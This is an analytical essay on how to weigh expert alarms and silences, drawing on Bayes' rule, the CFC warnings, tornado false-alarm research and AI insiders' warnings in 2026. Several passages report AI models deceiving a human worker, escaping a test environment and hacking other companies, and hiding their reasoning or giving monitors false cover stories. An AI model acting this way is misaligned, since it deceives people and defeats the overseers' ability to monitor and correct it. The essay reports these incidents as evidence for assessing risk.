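Tenure does not fully explain who warned early. Most of the people who signed the public calls had secure positions, but Szilard had no job when he started his campaign, and Mertz was a student when she first described Berg's plan to people who objected to it. Quake, Porteus and Mello were established scientists, but none of them went public about He Jiankui.

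Eight cases can't show that any of these conditions causes early warnings. If having a product on sale made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 70 chance that none of the four early cases had one and all four late cases did. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because these are famous cases and product sales fit them best of several conditions. The cases also omit fields in which researchers had no product, saw a danger and said nothing, since such fields leave few records.

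Since about 2005, some researchers have worried that deliberately sending messages to extraterrestrials could attract a hostile civilisation. They had no product to protect, which may have made it easier to warn, and their field is small. But the mechanism is speculative, and nobody can enforce a ban. In 2007, the international committee closest to a regulator drafted a principle that would have let a broadly representative international body decide whether to send messages, but nobody adopted it. The warnings did not stop transmissions, and AI Impacts lists one as recently as 2017.

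### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI met more of these conditions long ago. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that we should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage. There was no AI industry yet for him to have a financial stake in.

Today the companies that develop the most capable AI models already sell them, and many of their staff own equity. Testers can watch a model break into computers, so it is clear how that hazard could cause harm, but this is much less settled for some other hazards. AI Impacts points out that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction from AI, whereas physicists could at least calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

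AI also has no equivalent of the NIH in 1975. The developers fund their own research with money from customers and investors, who would lose from a long pause, so the companies would have to restrain themselves or be restrained by law. University professors have tenure but usually lack access to unreleased models. Two prominent professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a moratorium on frontier AI development, but no moratorium had begun by the end of that year.

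Some of the early conditions return briefly each time a company has finished a model but not yet released it. No customer depends on the model, and the company can still withhold it. But the company has already paid to train it and expects to earn that money back, a pressure Berg did not face when he postponed his experiment.

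## How outsiders should weigh an alarm or a silence, and how they respond

Outsiders should worry more if the few people who have used an unreleased AI model raise an alarm, and slightly less if they stay silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of each change.

### How much an alarm or a silence should change

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, the odds are 1 to 9. After some new evidence,

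new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hazard is real) / (chance of the evidence if it is not).

For an alarm, the fraction is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose a group of experts has a hit rate of 0.3, about the same as in the invented example of the five steps, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the starting probability is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. An alarm from these experts multiplies the odds by 6, which makes them 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. For silence, the fraction is 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, and the probability falls from 10% to about 8%.

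Suppose 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous. If experts warn about 30 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, 30 of their 75 alarms are right. They keep quiet about the other 925 technologies, 70 of which are dangerous.

Silence from this group is therefore weak reassurance. If precautions are worthwhile whenever the danger is at least 1% likely, they are still worthwhile after the experts have said nothing. Silence would lower the probability to about 1% only if the hit rate were 0.9. If a confidentiality agreement kept all the experts silent whether or not the hazard was real, their silence would not be evidence either way.

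Now suppose the experts also warn about a quarter of harmless technologies. An alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 and raises the probability from 10% to 12%, while silence lowers it to 9%. An alarm from this group should hardly change anyone's mind. But a group can be worth listening to even if most of its alarms are false. In the first example, 60% of the alarms were false, and an alarm quadrupled the estimated probability of danger.

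The response to an alarm should also depend on how likely the danger seemed beforehand. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, someone who thought the danger 1% likely should move to about 6% after an alarm, and someone who thought it 50% likely should move to 86%. Two people can therefore hear the same alarm, trust the experts equally and still disagree about what to do. Nobody has measured either rate for AI researchers, and the review of historical false alarms could not provide a false-alarm rate because it did not count harmless technologies.

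### Shared sources and self-interest

If two groups of experts make unrelated mistakes, alarms from both multiply the odds of danger by 36 (6 for each group), which raises the probability from 10% to 80%. The 1,000 signatures on an open letter can't be multiplied this way if every signatory is relying on one laboratory's test. If the test is wrong, all 1,000 are wrong, so the letter is about as informative as the test alone, and the probability stays near 40%.

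The signatures add evidence if the signatories checked the work. If they would have caught half of all mistaken tests, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.025 and the probability rises to 57%. A second laboratory using a different method would still raise it much more. The number of people who declined to sign also matters, since 1,000 signatures from 1,200 researchers are stronger evidence than 1,000 from 100,000. Later signatures are weaker evidence than the first few, because people are more willing to warn once others have.

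Silence can also come from a shared source. If five independent groups like the one in the first example kept quiet, the probability would fall to about 2%. If all five relied on the same safety test, it would stay near 8%.

The speaker's interests affect both rates. The table uses invented rates and starts each time from a 10% chance of danger.

| Who might warn | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after silence |
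|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts in the first example | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% | 8% |
| An employee who would lose money by warning | 0.1 | 0.01 | 53% | 9% |
| A competitor who would gain by warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% | 7% |

Employees rarely warn about their own company's technology, so their silence is almost no evidence that it is safe. An employee's alarm is strong evidence of danger, because few people would risk the consequences of warning about a danger they doubted. Competitors warn so readily that their alarms are weak evidence. Their silence is more reassuring than an employee's, since they have a reason to look for dangers and have not reported any.

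A penalty for warning discourages insincere alarms more than sincere but mistaken ones. Outsiders can also misjudge where someone's interest lies, since some people gain by warning.

### CFCs, from 1974 to the Montreal Protocol

People outside the industry correctly warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and some audiences acted on the warning much sooner than others. Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, identified CFCs as refrigerants with two colleagues in 1928. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers later sold them for spray cans, solvents and foam as well.

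In 1972, when nearly a billion pounds of CFCs a year were escaping into the air, the chemical company DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to the gases. In its invitation, DuPont called it prudent to investigate effects on plants and animals. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that 19 companies then set up a research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million. The manufacturers had asked a sensible question, but nobody yet knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

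Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained in *Nature* in June 1974 how CFCs destroy ozone. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. At a press conference, Molina and Rowland said that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays such as deodorants. Sprays then accounted for about half of the ozone-destroying emissions.

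Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the two chemists' science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly suggested that the pair were Soviet agents. Companies also worked privately to discourage government funding for research likely to find fault with CFCs. DuPont publicly promised to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a hazard to the ozone layer. But according to the writer Eugene Linden, the company set a tough standard for such evidence and constantly challenged Rowland.

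Some American consumers boycotted CFC sprays before the science was settled, and the manufacturer SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry and advertised sprays that used other gases. Almost every American company had switched by the time the government's ban on non-essential sprays took effect in 1978, partly because the alternatives were cheaper. Where alternatives seemed costly or unavailable, as in refrigeration, companies went on disputing the science. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, even though American companies had shown that CFCs weren't necessary.

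Political interest then faded. Anne Burford, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan, regarded ozone depletion as an unsubstantiated scare. DuPont had spent $15 million developing substitutes in the late 1970s, but Linden reports that the company nearly stopped this work soon after Reagan's election because it no longer expected further regulation.

In 1981 several Antarctic research stations measured ozone levels about 20% below normal, but none of their scientists published the result that year or compared it with another station's. Japanese scientists published similar measurements in 1984 without realising their significance. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone had been falling sharply every Antarctic spring, and the public soon knew about the "ozone hole". Andersen and colleagues say that the scientists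 most involved in ozone policy were not watching the Antarctic data because they did not expect a hole there.

Farman's report supported the original warning much more strongly than another signature would have, because his instruments did not depend on Molina and Rowland's calculations. He had not yet shown that CFCs were to blame, though he confidently told journalists that they were. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its limits on CFCs were modest at first but were later tightened until production almost ended.

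Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, points to the 13 years between the warning and the treaty and concludes that good science is not enough and only a disaster spurs action. This is roughly right about the treaty, although 34 countries had agreed on a framework for one in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. It is wrong about American spray cans, where people acted within four years of the warning on little more than a calculation.

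DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1986 it accepted the idea of international limits on CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

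The new evidence probably mattered, but DuPont's interests had changed too. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, so they could compete only if the law restricted CFCs. Once a treaty did that, a company with substitutes to sell had less to lose. DuPont's stake in the treaty does not prove the claim, made by some sceptics, that the manufacturers invented the ozone scare to sell replacements as their patents expired. The manufacturers had spent more than a decade denying the danger, and by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of CFCs had switched to fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs.

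### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Many experts worry that a false alarm will lead people to ignore the next alarm. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because an alarm from a group with a high false-alarm rate is weaker evidence of danger. Researchers have studied how false alarms affect people's responses mostly with American tornado warnings, and their results conflict.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12–29% more people, other things being equal. Unlike a survey, the study measured actual deaths. But it does not show whether the people who died had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

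Two surveys asked people what they did:

- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 storms or warnings. Where the county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower.
- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-east. The county's ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted. The results leave room for a fall in the odds of at most about 6% for each 10 points, much less than in the telephone survey.

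Trainor and colleagues questioned people while their memories were fresh, but in only 17 counties, so anything else that differed between those counties could explain the result. Only 11% of the households responded, and the sample had too many older people. Lim and colleagues covered far more counties but relied on older memories. Nearly all the warnings in many of those counties had been false, which makes it harder to detect the effect of a lower share of false warnings.

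In both surveys, people tended to underestimate how often warnings were false. In Trainor's, 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. In Lim's, people estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, when the true average was about 87%. People are unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they haven't noticed. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who perceived more errors trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to act on a future warning, but that warning was hypothetical. By contrast, Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to report having acted.

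Experiments avoid the differences between counties by assigning people to more or less reliable warnings. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a game that 2,000 British participants played for ten rounds. In each round they saw a forecast and said how much of their 500 points, worth £5, they would pay for protection against extreme weather. In the first nine rounds, about a quarter of the warnings were false for one group and 58% for another. In the tenth, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among participants who received a warning in that round, the first group offered an average of 330 points and the second offered 305, only 8% less.

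That is much less than experience alone would have justified. Disaster had followed about 75% of the warnings in the first group and 42% in the second. Someone with no particular dislike of risk who ignored the stated probabilities and went only by those shares would have offered about 370 points in the first group and 210 in the second. Participants gave more weight to the probability in the forecast than to their group's record of false alarms.

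In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) also found that stating a probability helped. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they followed the advice less when 68% of the recommendations were false alarms than when 64% were. Reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level did not significantly improve compliance, and reducing them a lot led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of frost improved both compliance and the quality of decisions.

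In extreme cases, people do stop responding to alarms. In Carnation, a small American town below a dam, the evacuation alarm has gone off falsely several times. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor says he drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up". A faulty siren is harder to excuse than a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, even though the feared eruption never came.

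Together, the studies suggest that people's response to warnings is more likely to weaken slightly than to collapse. This may not hold for experts' alarms, because a forecaster issues many warnings and a researcher may issue only one.

### Are AI developers' warnings marketing?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the largest version in case people used it for fake news or spam. Critics accused the company of using the warning as publicity, a charge AI developers still face. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated now, but the precaution delayed the full release by only nine months, so it could have been worthwhile even if serious misuse was unlikely.

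OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's training and risks, described how the model had deceived a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The article argues that companies publish such stories voluntarily and that they may be "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission is a serious fault, because readers could not tell how much the model had done by itself. But publication is no longer entirely voluntary, since California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

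Accusations that AI companies benefit from warning about their own technology grew in April 2026, when Anthropic said it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its capabilities. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared such announcements to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic, and argued that they help keep regulators at bay. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* also says some AI scientists and developers have direct incentives to create fear.

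Defenders of the companies can reply that frightening customers about your own product is a strange way to sell it. The makers of asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs all played down the dangers of their products. Companies that did use fear usually directed it at a rival. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his competitors' alternating current as dangerous. The phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt" originally described how IBM's salespeople talked about other companies' computers. An AI company's warnings are more like these cases when it says that only responsible developers like itself should build powerful models. But people with no AI product to sell had warned of similar dangers long before these companies existed.

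Withholding a model also costs a company sales. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company seeking publicity could have done the same, so the delay alone doesn't show why Anthropic waited.

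A company's motive is also a poor guide to whether its warning is true, because a company can profit from announcing a real danger. Tests by outsiders are a better guide. Bender's complaint about distraction could be fair whether or not a warning is true, since even a true one can take attention away from other harms.

A company's announcement often contains both claims that help the company and claims that hurt it, and outsiders can weigh them separately. "Our model is powerful enough to be dangerous" may attract customers, so without outside tests it deserves little more weight than the competitor's alarm in the table. "Our safeguards failed, and we took weeks to notice" deserves more weight, closer to that of the employee's alarm, because it gives customers a reason to leave and regulators a reason to investigate.

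## What AI researchers have said about the dangers of their work

Alan Turing warned in 1951, before there was an AI industry, that people might lose control of intelligent machines. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, writing in *Science*, pointed to a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Wiener argued that a machine that learns can do things its makers did not foresee, and do them too fast for anyone to step in. He concluded that its makers need to be sure beforehand that its goal is the one they really want. Samuel dismissed the danger in the same journal, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

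By 2023 many insiders had come to share Wiener's view. That March an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but TIME notes that the most powerful people did not sign it. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in May so that he could speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner, and that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10–20%. Later in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined him in signing a 22-word statement that made no commitments but said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

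The next warnings were about particular companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized its signatories for giving few details. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

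### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, employees of AI companies published a joint statement. It had 1,134 signatures that evening (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison recorded 1,324 signatures on 2 August.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems design their successors, AI capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist for slowing them all together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

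The AI workers discussed in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later, with a neutral body to verify that every company complied.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. In its endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI accepts that the world may at some point need to pace the development of frontier models.

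Most of the signatories were therefore agreeing with their employer in public, which takes little courage. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 (24%) signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly half of the signatories of "Right to Warn", who were criticising their employers, signed anonymously. Anthropic's staff provided 533 of the signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Google employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom do not work on frontier models, so 191 signatures are weak evidence of what its AI researchers think. The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who may know no more about an unreleased model than MacKenzie's generals knew about missile tests.

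The signatories disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them left. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. The thousand signatures are good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down. They are much weaker evidence that these insiders expect a catastrophe, since both Sawyer and Gao could accept the text.

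### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed any rival would be less responsible.

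Reports differ on the date of the resignation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday (7 September). Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gives Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives late on Tuesday. Tuesday 8 September is almost certainly right, because X encodes the time in each post's ID number, and the ID of one colleague's reply corresponds to about 9:30 that evening, Eastern time.

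That colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align them.

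These replies are stronger evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than Coxon's resignation is. People who leave a company may be unusually worried or unusually unhappy there. Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic and led teams on the problem, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of up to $2 trillion, so they had reasons not to agree publicly that it had no plan. But Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July statement, so counting that statement and this exchange as separate warnings partly counts the same people twice.

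Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in it. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as severely. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to skip steps. An outsider could have made the same prediction from the company's incentives. As an insider, he could add the claim that his colleagues privately believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

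Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed more than the message. Most Americans had turned against new data centres in early 2026, so an attack on AI companies reached a public that already disliked them. People may also believe a claim more readily the more often they hear it, an effect that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the hundredfold difference in views between Coxon's post and Sharma's doesn't make Coxon's claim any more likely to be true.

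Amodei soon asked for more than he had in July. By 14 September he had published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers had backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

### David Robinson and the anonymous employees

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches. He announced that he was leaving in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

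Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes the departing employee, Robinson, as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Trial and error works well when a chatbot gives a silly answer, because the company can fix it the next day. Robinson argued that failures become more serious as models become more capable, and cited OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue in tests. He wanted AI companies to be run like nuclear plants.

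Robinson was describing how OpenAI works from day to day, which outsiders can't easily observe or verify. Similarly, before the Challenger launch, no published document would have told an outsider how Thiokol's managers were treating the engineers' doubts. Robinson also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and a reader who trusts OpenAI could accept everything he says about its pace and still think the pace acceptable.

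On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The report drew on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills wrote that researchers had struggled to contain the models in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees reportedly disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

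An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

This is the most specific of the 2026 warnings, because an evaluator with access to the models could look for hidden reasoning. Its weakness is that the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the sources saw different experiments or had all read the same internal memo. One proposal under debate was to keep the best models inside the companies permanently. If that happens, the public will depend even more on employees like these for warnings.

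### Why surveys of AI researchers disagree

People who write open letters or resign in public are self-selected. Surveys should represent the whole field better, but two large ones seem to contradict each other.

| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | Late 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| How the survey found them | Papers at major conferences and in journals | Papers posted on a preprint site |
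| Question | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median answer of 5% | 3% named existential risk |

The results are compatible. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is certain to cause a lot of fraud. If someone asks them for the probability of extinction, all 100 say 5%, and a newspaper can report that experts see a 5% chance of human extinction. If someone asks what worries them most, they may all say fraud, and another newspaper can report that no expert's main worry is extinction.

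O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for a probability of extinction doesn't let people describe the risks of AI in other terms. The survey answers support their first criticism. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median rose from 5% to 10% when the question was about people losing *control* of AI and dying out or losing power as a result. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The 2023 survey produced the same two medians. Many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind, and the wording influenced their answers.

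The 3% figure depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. Respondents wrote in their own words, and the researchers assigned each of the 3,718 answers to up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk (3.4%) was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), though all three could describe the same fear. Together, the three cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. The upper figure would put the combined category fourth, just behind misinformation. Combining the categories for misuse and careless use would bring them to nearly 25%, so ordinary misuse would still rank higher. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

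Sampling is a problem too. The London researchers invited 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They used answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of these people worked at universities or research organisations. The rest were spread across industry and government, and some only applied AI to other subjects, so very few respondents can have seen an unreleased frontier model.

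Both surveys are also old. O'Donovan and colleagues published their results in March 2026, but the respondents had answered nearly two years earlier. Both surveys were done before AI models broke into real companies during tests, so the answers might be quite different now.

Other surveys suggest that many AI researchers see large benefits as well as large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In the London survey, 87% thought that the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, while 57% of the British public did. So researchers can think AI is very dangerous and still be glad to work on it, which may help explain why so few signatories of the July statement resigned.

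The evidence lacks a survey of frontier developers' own staff with a known number of people invited. Such a survey could test Marks's claim that senior employees worry more, and Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously than OpenAI's. Either company could run one anonymously in a week. The July statement cannot replace a survey because it does not count the people who read it and decided not to sign.

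### How accurate AI experts' forecasts have been

A warning about a future capability is partly a forecast, so experts' past forecasts can help readers judge how much to trust it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 specialists, some of them in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

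Nobody can score those answers yet, but in 2025 the institute scored the two groups' shorter-term forecasts. Overall the groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%.

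The institute has since set up a panel of several hundred experts who regularly answer questions about AI. In late 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. If that chance were spread evenly over the 15 years, it would be about 4% in the first year. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. One surprise can't refute a 60% forecast, but it is in the same direction as the earlier errors.

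Experts have also overestimated the effects of their technology. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI did become good at reading scans, and Hinton was wrong mainly about what would follow from that. Warnings of extinction could be wrong in the same way. Someone could correctly predict that AI will soon outperform people at research but be wrong that it will escape human control.

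Accurate short-term forecasts don't seem to settle how large the existential risk is, either. In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast the next few years accurately did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than everyone else. But the record suggests that an expert who waits until a dangerous capability looks close is likely to warn too late.

### How early, specific and costly the warnings were

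The table compares the main statements. The judgements of cost are rough.

| Warning | How specific | Cost to the speakers | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Names extinction, but no cause or date | Little | A "global priority" |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Names a cause: AI that automates AI research | Little, since two employers endorsed it | Tools for a possible slowdown |
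| Coxon, September 2026 | Gives a period but no new incident | His job and his future Anthropic shares | That colleagues rethink their work |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | A probability, and the lack of a plan | Risk of angering their employer | No particular policy |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Describes how OpenAI works | His job | Safety practices like a nuclear plant's |
| Anonymous employees, November 2026 | Describes how unreleased models behave | Little, unless someone identifies them | In some cases, an end to training new models |

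Whether these warnings were early depends on the harm. The July statement came too late to prevent the first cases of AI models breaking into other companies' computers. It was early as a warning about the loss of control its signatories feared, since even the unreleased models Mills describes fell short of surpassing people in virtually every field.

Whether a warning comes in time depends just as much on how long it takes to act. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs. If AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, governments would have about four years from Coxon's post to agree on limits, and the signatories say governments do not yet have the tools to enforce any. Turing and Wiener gave far more notice, but governments had no frontier models to regulate in 1960.

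Researchers who sacrificed more to give a warning have not always given more detail. Coxon made the largest publicly known sacrifice, but his post contained little that an outsider could check. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was easier to test, because a regulator could ask the company for its plan.

### Are near-term harms being crowded out?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices have made extinction the main subject of the public debate, drawing attention away from harms already occurring. Their respondents most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects of AI. The British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey. O'Donovan's team wants policymakers to concentrate on risks like these, which affect some groups more than others.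 Women in the survey, for instance, were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%).

The 2026 statements give this complaint some support. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention jobs, bias, privacy or disinformation. It is also convenient for a company to discuss a future catastrophe that governments must help prevent, rather than current harms for which it might be sued. Two thirds of the London respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

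But the survey can't show that one worry displaces another, because it measured what researchers care about, not how legislators spend their time or where research money goes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about the public, but one worry could still displace the other in a parliament, where time for debate is limited, or in a safety team with ten researchers.

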